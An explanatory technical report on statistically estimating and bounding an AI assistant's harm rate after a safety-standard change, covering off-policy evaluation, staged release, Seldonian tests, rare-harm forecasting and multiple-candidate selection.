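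A more cautious system could also change how much harm the same response causes, because people might trust its answers more if it sometimes declines to give one. Nahar and colleagues looked for this increase in trust and didn't find it. They used general-knowledge questions, and the refusals cited missing or conflicting information, so refusals on safety grounds could affect trust differently.

### Retraining on the changed data

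A developer might respond to these changes by retraining the assistant on each new set of conversations. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process converges if the loss function is well behaved and users don't react too strongly to small changes in the model. The result is a *performatively stable* model, meaning that no other model has a lower loss on the data that results from deploying it. A different model might still have a lower loss on the data from its own deployment than the stable model has on the data from its deployment.

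Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that the best model is harder to find than a stable one, because checking stability requires data from that model alone, while checking that it is the best requires knowing how people would react to every alternative. Even the best model by this measure may not be best for the public. The assistant that drove away half of the people with sensitive questions had a lower harm rate, which an optimiser would count as an improvement.

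### Long conversations

Small differences between two assistants can build up over a conversation, because each answer becomes part of the context for the next. Suppose the new assistant has a 5% chance at each turn of giving an answer that changes the conversation's direction. After 20 turns, about 64% of conversations will have diverged from the logged ones, and in those conversations the log no longer shows what the user would have said.

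The effect on harm can be large even if no single answer looks worse. Suppose that after each reply from the old assistant, 1% of the people who have so far asked only routine questions switch to sensitive ones and keep asking them. The new assistant is chattier, and 2% switch after each of its replies. After 30 replies, 26% of the people who began with routine questions will have switched with the old assistant, and 45% with the new one. Replaying the old conversations from that point would give a violation rate of 1.7% for the next answer, but the real rate would be 2.3%.

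A developer can try to capture this by having a language model play the user for the whole conversation, but the result depends on how realistic the simulated user is. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found in *Flipping the Dialogue* that models trained as helpful assistants simulate users poorly, because they write complete, tidy requests and real people seldom do. When the researchers used a model trained to imitate users, GPT-4o's score on coding and mathematics conversations fell from 74.6% to 57.4%.

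### Fixed responses and self-generated ones

Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that judging a fixed set of responses need not reveal the risk of the responses a model writes itself. The argument goes as follows:

1. General principles often conflict or leave a case open, so a model has to decide whether to answer, refuse or ask for clarification. Its decision appears in what it writes.
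2. Both evaluations use the same prompts. In one, the model writes responses with probabilities π(y|x). In the other, a dataset supplies responses with probabilities q(y|x), which don't depend on the model.
3. Both evaluations use the same loss, which lies between 0 and a maximum L.
4. The two risks therefore differ by the average, over prompts, of the difference in expected loss between the two sets of responses.
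5. This difference is at most 2L × TV. TV is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event.
6. If losses can range from −L to L, some loss function reaches this limit. A fixed dataset therefore gives the right risk for every possible loss only if its responses have the same distribution as the model's own.

The mathematics is correct, but the bound in step 5 is twice as large as it needs to be. If the old medication assistant's answers are the fixed dataset, the two assistants differ on 10% of questions, and the share of cautious answers on those questions differs by 40 points. The total variation distance (TV) is therefore 0.04, and the bound is 8 percentage points. For losses between 0 and L, a bound of L × TV is enough, which gives 4 points. The actual difference is 0.72 points. This calculation treats all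 cautious answers as identical. If TV were calculated over exact wording, it would be close to 1 because two models rarely write the same text, and the bound would rule out almost nothing.

The argument shows that fixed responses alone don't determine a model's risk. The error may still be small for every harm people care about, since the loss function that reaches the limit may be artificial. Off-policy evaluation can also still work where q and π overlap enough, because importance weights can correct for the difference between them.

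The formal model also leaves out how most tests with fixed responses work. In Razeghi's definition, neither the dataset nor the loss depends on the model being tested, so every model gets the same score. Real preference tests usually ask a model to choose between two responses, so the score does depend on the model. The proof doesn't cover how those choices relate to what the model would write.

Razeghi adds that the problem is clearer in long conversations. That is plausible, but the proof covers only one prompt and one response. It also assumes that both evaluations use the same prompts, which isn't true when users react. Replay avoids the problem the proof describes because the model writes its own responses, but the prompts can still be wrong.

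### Worst-case bounds

A developer who can't predict how conditions will change can instead calculate the highest harm rate over every distribution that is close to the observed one. Blanchet, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*, measure closeness by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

D(P‖P0) = Σ P log(P/P0)

P0 is the observed distribution and P is a possible future one. The divergence is zero if they are identical. The set contains every P with a divergence of at most δ. The researchers look for the lowest reward in this set, and the same result for the highest harm is

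worst-case harm = minimum over α > 0 of {α log E0[exp(h/α)] + αδ}

E0 is the average over the observed data. The formula replaces a search over all possible distributions with a search over a single number, α. When h is always 0 or 1 and the observed harm rate is v0, the answer is the largest v for which

v log(v/v0) + (1 − v) log((1 − v)/(1 − v0)) ≤ δ

For the medication example, v0 is 1.28%. The rise in sensitive questions from 10% to 25% is a divergence of

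0.25 log(0.25/0.10) + 0.75 log(0.75/0.90) = 0.092

With δ set to 0.092, the worst-case harm rate is 8.5%, five times the 1.70% that this shift produces. The worst case is this high because the set contains every change of that size, including ones that make violations much more common within each kind of question. If the developer allows only the share of sensitive questions to change, the same δ gives a worst case of exactly 1.70%. Wang and colleagues also criticize sets that let everything change at once as unnecessarily conservative.

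The bound also depends heavily on δ:

| δ | Worst-case harm rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.28% |
| 0.001 | 1.8% |
| 0.01 | 3.2% |
| 0.092 | 8.5% |
| 0.2 | 13.3% |

A developer could support almost any conclusion by choosing δ after seeing this table. Blanchet and colleagues concede that the choice is "more a managerial decision rather than a scientific procedure" and suggest estimating δ from past differences. Using data on voters in 101 Michigan cities, they repeatedly compared a random fifth of the cities with the rest, and about 90% of the estimates of δ were below 0.2. A developer could compare past releases in the same way, but would have to assume that the next change will be no larger than earlier ones.

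Another limitation is that the set includes only distributions over events that P0 already allows, whatever the value of δ. The "worst case" therefore leaves out any task that never occurs in the observed data, such as one involving photos of pill bottles.

### Staged release

The most direct way to learn how people react to the new assistant is to give it to a small share of users first. If the developer chooses these users at random and compares them with users of the old assistant over the same period, outside events, such as a news story, affect both groups equally, so any systematic difference in what the two groups ask comes from the assistant.

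Changes in the questions users ask are much easier to detect than changes in harm. Suppose the new assistant attracts more sensitive questions, so that they make up 25% of its conversations and 10% of the old assistant's. About 100 conversations per group, each with a different user, give an 80% chance of detecting this difference. The new assistant would produce only about two violations in those conversations, and comparing harm rates directly would take thousands, as the first section showed. The developer can instead combine the observed share of sensitive questions with the violation rates from the replay, and so estimate an overall violation rate of 1.70% before most users have the new assistant. Smaller changes take more data to detect. A rise from 10% to 12% would take about 3,800 conversations per group.

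The developer should assign whole users, not single conversations, to each version of the model, because people carry their habits from one conversation to the next. Data from the first few days can also be misleading. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), which compared how varied 246 people's phrasing was as they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, describes two opposing influences on people who switch: experience with the old model and initial exploration of the new one. People who stop using the model produce no more logs, so the developer also has to count how many users return and contact some of those who don't.

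Mistral moved its users to the new interface in phases. A phased rollout can serve as an experiment if the company picks the order at random, but otherwise early and late users may differ in other ways. A small first stage also can't show reactions that depend on having many users. For example, a trick for getting around cautious answers might spread online only once millions of people have a reason to look for one. Larger stages can show such reactions, but they expose more people to any harm.

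Staging is harder to justify when a revision loosens the rules. Kireyev points out that testing a system that refuses less means deliberately answering risky requests that the existing one would refuse.

If the harm rate in the first stage differs from the forecast, the developer can find out which kind of shift caused it. Suppose the rate is 2.1% instead of 1.28%. The developer first reruns the old questions on the released assistant. If the result is still 1.28%, the model hasn't changed. Reweighting those questions to the new mix gives 1.70%, so the change in mix accounts for 0.42 points of the rise. The other 0.4 points must come from something the old questions don't contain, such as rephrased requests, new tasks or longer conversations. Someone has to read the new violations to find out which.

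## Deciding whether the new standard is met

Suppose the new standard allows violations in at most 1.5% of conversations. The medication developer's estimate of 1.28% is below the limit, but an assistant whose true rate is exactly 1.5% would also get an estimate below the limit about half the time. Even if the true rate is 1.8%, a replay of 1,000 conversations gives an estimate below 1.5% about a quarter of the time.

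A release decision therefore needs an *upper confidence bound*, a figure that falls below the true rate in at most a small share δ of samples, usually 5%. For a large sample, the usual approximation is

upper bound = estimate + 1.645 × standard error

The assistant passes with 10,000 replayed conversations, which give a bound of 1.46%, but the same estimate from 1,000 conversations would give a bound of 1.86%, and the assistant would fail.

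### Bounds from old logs

An evaluator who has only logs from the old assistant has to allow for the importance weights. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, compared several ways to do this. They wanted to show that a new policy earns at least a certain reward, so they used lower bounds, but the standard inequalities also give upper bounds on harm. Hoeffding's inequality needs only the number of cases n and the largest possible weighted harm b:

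upper bound = estimate + b √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

The empirical Bernstein inequality also uses the sample variance s² of the weighted harms:

upper bound = estimate + √(2s² ln(2/δ) / n) + 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

Both hold for any distribution of harms. In the medication log of 10,000 conversations, b is 1.8, and the 95% bounds are:

| Method | Upper bound on the new harm rate |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 3.48% |
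| Empirical Bernstein | 1.74% |
| Normal approximation | 1.46% |

*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that strict bounds are usually too pessimistic, so people use normal approximations in practice. A normal approximation seems fine when no weight exceeds 1.8. It would be a mistake in the example of the missing emergency number, where a log of 1,000 conversations usually gave an estimate of zero with a standard error of zero. In that example b is 1,000 and the strict bounds are far above 100%, which makes it clear that the log is not evidence of safety. In the ordinary medication example, the Bernstein bound would drop below 1.5% with about 32,000 logged conversations.

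Thomas and colleagues' method handles very large weights by capping the weighted rewards. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. They tested the method on 100,000 runs of a simulated car that has to climb a hill. Rewards were between 0 and 1, but a weighted reward could in theory reach about 2.5 billion. The average weighted reward was 0.191. Their method gave a lower bound of 0.154, while Hoeffding's inequality gave −5,831,000 and the Bernstein inequality gave −129,703. In a second test, on simulated website advertising, their method needed 2 million visitor histories to show that a policy with 0.086 clicks per visitor was better than one with 0.0765.

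Capping weighted harms would make a policy look safer, so an evaluator should apply this method to compliant answers instead. Subtracting a lower bound on the share of compliant answers from 1 gives an upper bound on the share of harmful ones. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) gets its upper bounds in an equivalent way, by subtracting the largest possible return from every return before weighting.

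Counting compliant answers also gives some protection against missing overlap, which can invalidate an ordinary bound. In the earlier log with no cautious answers to sensitive questions, the weighted violations came to only 1.10%. The weighted compliant answers would come to 89.9%, so the harm rate would be at most 10.1% before sampling error. This calculation in effect treats the 9% of conversations with no counterpart in the log as violations. The protection requires exact probabilities for both policies, and it raises the Bernstein bound in the ordinary medication log from 1.74% to 2.19%.

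### Seldonian safety tests

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, make a test of this kind part of the learning algorithm. They call such algorithms *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user supplies a measure of undesirable behaviour, g, which is above zero when a solution is unacceptable, and chooses δ. An algorithm a that learns from data D must then satisfy

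Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

For the medication assistant, g could be V(π1,h1) − 1.5%. The algorithm works in four steps:

1. Divide the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to choose a candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass the test.
3. Use the second part to calculate an upper bound on g for that candidate.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is zero or less, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

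The user doesn't have to know which settings of a model cause harm. According to UMass' *AI Safety* page on the method, it can be enough to recognise and label undesirable behaviour in past records. When a specification changes, the labels have to change too, because g then measures something else.

The 95% means that at most 5% of data sets would lead the algorithm to return an unacceptable solution, but a larger share of the solutions it returns may be unacceptable. Suppose a developer tests 100 assistants, of which 90 are barely over the limit and 10 are comfortably under it. If 5% of the bad ones and half of the good ones pass, the developer releases about five good assistants and four or five bad ones.

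Thomas and colleagues tested a Seldonian algorithm on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The policy set the insulin dose before a meal, and g measured whether a new policy would cause more low blood sugar than the existing one. For comparison, they ran a standard algorithm that used importance sampling to pick the policy with the best estimate. Although its objective penalized low blood sugar, it often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial policy after one to five months of data. The researchers used an approximate bound, so the guarantee was also approximate.

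"No Solution Found" is a legitimate answer when the limit is impossible to meet or the sample is too small for the confidence the user wants. It doesn't mean that the candidate is unsafe. With a true rate of 1.28%, the new medication assistant would fail the 1.5% test about 38% of the time on a sample of 10,000 replayed conversations, and 20% of the time on a sample of about 16,000.

The researchers suggest keeping the existing system when no solution passes, but this can be the worse choice after a change of specification. The old medication assistant violates the new standard in 2.0% of conversations, so keeping it means using an assistant known to be over the limit to avoid one that might be. A relative test, like the one in the diabetes experiment, requires only that the new assistant be no worse than the old one. The new assistant would pass easily, since the improvement in the reweighted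 log was 0.72 points with a standard error of 0.08. A developer could reasonably require the relative test for replacing the old assistant and the absolute test for claiming that the standard is met.

### Very rare harms

Some harms are serious enough that a standard might tolerate them only once in 10 million conversations. A test will probably find none, but that doesn't make the rate zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no violations in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper bound:

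p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 conversations without a violation, the violation rate could still be 0.03%, or 3,000 in 10 million. Ruling out a rate above one in 10 million takes about 30 million conversations if none contains a violation, and about 47 million if one does.

The cases must also be independent and resemble real use, and the grader must catch every violation. If it catches only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. If it wrongly flags one acceptable answer in 1,000, experts will have to read 30,000 false alarms from 30 million responses. If those responses come from a million long conversations, they may provide little more evidence than a million independent cases.

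*Stratified sampling* makes rare harms easier to find by grading more of the conversations where they are likely. Suppose a quick screen marks 1% of conversations as high-risk, and the developer grades 5,000 from that group and 5,000 from the rest. Graders find ten violations in the first group and none in the second. The raw rate is 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%, but weighting each group by its real share, as for a reference set, gives

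0.01 × (10/5,000) + 0.99 × (0/5,000) = 0.002%

or 2 in 100,000. A simple random sample of 10,000 conversations would probably have contained no violations.

The upper bound improves much less. The 5,000 clean cases from the low-risk group show only that its rate is below 0.06%, or 60 in 100,000, which is 30 times the overall estimate. The developer still needs about 3/p clean low-risk cases to show by sampling alone that the rate is below p. Stratifying avoids this only if the developer has another reason to believe the low-risk group is safe, such as a filter that makes the harmful response impossible there.

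*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from test results. For each test question, the evaluator estimates the probability p that the model would respond harmfully. Even a tiny p can be informative. If the harm is a specific sentence, for example, the evaluator can calculate p from the model's word probabilities without waiting for the model to write the sentence. The method converts each p to a score, −log(−log p), and assumes that in the upper tail, the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score falls linearly as the score rises. It fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it to questions rarer than any in the test.

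Suppose the ten worst of 1,000 test questions have probabilities from one in a million up to one in 10,000, and the scores fit the line perfectly:

| How rare the question is | Probability of the harmful response |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (tested) | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 (tested) | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 in a million | 6.5% |

No tested question was likely to produce the harm, but among a million questions put to the model, we should expect one with about a 6.5% chance of doing so. This forecast depends heavily on a few observations. If the line had passed through 0.02% instead of 0.01% for the worst tested question, the forecast would be about 14%. According to the paper, the forecasts are sensitive to which questions happen to be in the test.

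The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples, but the line holds only for some kinds of distribution. The test questions must also come from the same distribution as the real ones. The result is a best estimate, not an upper bound, so it is better suited to warning of a problem than to certifying a limit of one in 10 million.

### Choosing among many candidates

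A developer who trains 20 versions of the medication assistant and picks the one with the lowest estimate will usually underestimate its harm. Suppose all 20 have a true rate of 1.5%, and the developer replays 10,000 conversations with each. On average, the lowest estimate will be about 1.27%, similar to that of the new assistant in the earlier examples. Each version has a 5% chance of passing the test, so there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

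The simplest remedy is to pick the best candidate on one sample and test it on another, as Seldonian algorithms do. Another is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides δ by the number of candidates. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (2020) points out that combining the bounds this way gives a valid bound for whichever policy the evaluator selects. With 20 candidates, each bound needs a confidence level of 99.75%, and the upper bound for an estimate of 1.28% rises from 1.46% to 1.60%.

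Retesting causes the same problem. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents an algorithm that returns a policy below a chosen level of performance with probability at most δ, but this guarantee covers each run separately. If δ is 0.05, a developer who adjusts the assistant after each failure and runs up to ten tests in total could have about a 40% chance of passing a version that is right at the limit, even with fresh data each time. Reusing the same test data can be worse, because the developer may adjust the assistant to suit those particular conversations.

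**SNPL.** Dividing the data leaves less for each step, and correcting for thousands of candidates makes every bound wide. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, designed a method that uses all the data for both choosing and testing. The developer names a goal to improve and several *guardrails*, outcomes that must not get worse than the old policy's by more than a set proportion. The method then works as follows:

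1. Calculate a confidence bound for every guardrail and note each candidate's worst result.
2. Add random noise to that result and to the pass mark, and put candidates that pass on a short list.
3. Recalculate the bounds for the short list with a slightly smaller δ.
4. Return the candidate with the best estimated goal among those that pass every guardrail, or the old policy if none does.

Because of the noise, changing any single observation barely affects the probability of getting a particular short list. The list therefore can't depend much on chance variation in the data, and a small correction is enough. The probability that the returned policy breaks any guardrail is at most δ. This guarantee requires independent observations, a finite list of candidates fixed in advance, and known action probabilities that never fall below a fixed minimum. The last condition practically rules out using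 the exact wording of a language model's answers as the action, but a developer could use the method to decide when an assistant should give a cautious answer.

Cho and colleagues tested SNPL on data about text messages from a large technology company, with 2,949 candidate policies and guardrails on user retention and the cost of messages. The table shows how often each method yielded a policy to recommend over the old one. The second row comes from artificial data in which the effects were easier to detect.

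| Data | SNPL | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Text messages, 12,000 observations | 99% | 34% |
| Artificial data, 2,500 policies | 20% | 54% |

SNPL never recommended a policy that broke a guardrail in the text-message tests. One alternative split the data and used a normal approximation. With 500 observations or fewer, up to 44% of the policies it recommended broke a guardrail, although δ was 10%. In the second row, the best alternative was a plain Bonferroni correction, so SNPL is worth its complexity mainly when effects are small and there are many candidates.

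A model with a good average score can also give some very bad answers. *StepCOPS* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) chooses between language models by their 10th percentile, the score that 90% of a model's answers reach or exceed. It compared 24 candidates, made from six models, each with two system prompts and two randomness settings. Three AI judges scored each answer from 0 to 100, and the final score was their median minus a penalty for disagreement. The candidate with the highest average, 82.4, ranked only 18th by 10th percentile, with 49.6.

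The method uses 4,000 prompts to propose a floor for each candidate and 2,500 new ones to test it. In one example, the proposed floor was 62.4, and 209 of the 2,500 answers scored below it. If the true 10th percentile had been lower than the floor, at least 250 such answers would have been expected, and the probability of 209 or fewer would have been at most about 0.29%. With a Bonferroni correction for 24 candidates, that probability must be no higher than 0.05/24, or 0.21%, so this candidate would fail.

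StepCOPS instead uses *Holm's procedure*, which tests the strongest result first and relaxes the threshold after each success. Nine candidates had already passed, so the threshold for the tenth was 0.05/15, or 0.33%. It passed and had the highest certified floor, so the method selected it. Its average was 78.6 and its 10th percentile was 65.1, the second best of the 24.

With at least 95% probability, every floor that StepCOPS certifies is at or below the candidate's true 10th percentile. This guarantee holds only if the developer fixes the candidates, judges and scoring rules in advance, draws the two sets of prompts separately, and uses independent test prompts from one fixed distribution. In 500 trials, the chosen candidate's floor was valid 96.4% of the time, and the method declined to choose a candidate in 2.4% of trials.

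Shihab and colleagues stress that the guarantee covers the judges' scores, not harm to people, and that it doesn't extend to particular groups or to changed conditions after release. The 10th percentile is also a poor measure of rare harm. If 1% of an assistant's answers were dangerous and scored zero, its 10th percentile score would hardly change.

### Several limits at once

An assistant that refuses every question can satisfy almost any limit on harmful answers, so a standard usually needs a limit on needless refusals too. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues allow any number of limits, each with its own g and δ. A developer who tests one fixed candidate and releases it only if it passes every test doesn't need to divide δ between the limits, because an assistant that breaks a limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that limit. However, requiring a candidate to pass every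 test makes good candidates fail more often. If the new assistant has a 62% chance of passing each of two independent tests, its chance of passing both is 38%.

Two limits can also be incompatible. If s is the share of sensitive questions that get a detailed answer, the medication assistant's harm rate under the new standard is

1.10% + 1.8% × s

A limit of 1.5% therefore allows detailed answers to at most 22% of sensitive questions. If experts decide that 30% of these questions should get a detailed answer, giving those answers raises the harm rate to 1.64%. More data won't produce an assistant that meets both limits. The developer has to make the detailed answers safer or change one of the limits. Combining the two measures into a single score would hide the conflict, because good results on one could make up for failures on the other.

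Averages can hide harm to one group in the same way. In another of the Seldonian experiments, standard algorithms predicted the grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams. They tended to predict grades too high for men and too low for women, with a gap of about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. These errors would partly cancel in an overall average. When the researchers set a limit on the gap, their algorithm kept it within 0.05 points.

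Checking a separate limit for each group requires enough data from each group. A group that makes up 5% of conversations supplies only about 500 of 10,000 sampled conversations. If its violation rate is also 1.28%, the upper bound is 2.1%, so the group fails the 1.5% test that the whole population passes. Stratified sampling helps here too.

*Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2024) presents a method that accounts for variation between individual cases. It gives a range that should contain the outcome of a new case under the new policy with a chosen probability. This could be useful when the outcome is a score of how severe a harm is. But for violations that occur 1% of the time, a 95% range could contain only "no violation".

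### Forecasts frozen before release

All these guarantees depend on assumptions that may fail after release, so the developer should record the forecast beforehand and check it later, as Williams and colleagues did for GPT-5.4. A useful record contains the estimate and its upper bound, the version of the standard, the grader and its instructions, the sampling method and the release rule. Without it, a developer who sees a disappointing result can change the grader or redefine a violation until the forecast looks right.

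After release, the same grader scores a random sample of real conversations. Suppose the forecast was 1.28% and the observed rate is 1.6%, each from 10,000 conversations. The difference of 0.32 percentage points has a standard error of 0.17, so it could be due to chance, though only barely. But the upper bound on the observed rate is 1.81%, so the developer can no longer claim that the assistant meets the 1.5% limit, whether or not the forecast was sound.

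One release is weak evidence of whether the bounds are reliable, since even a correct 95% bound fails one time in 20. If the bounds were correct, four or more failures in 20 independent forecasts would have a probability of 1.6%, so seeing that many failures would be strong evidence that the bounds are too low. The developer should include forecasts for assistants that failed the test wherever a limited trial provides results for them. Assistants are released partly because their estimates happened to be low, so their real harm rates will tend to be higher than forecast even if the method is unbiased across all the candidates.
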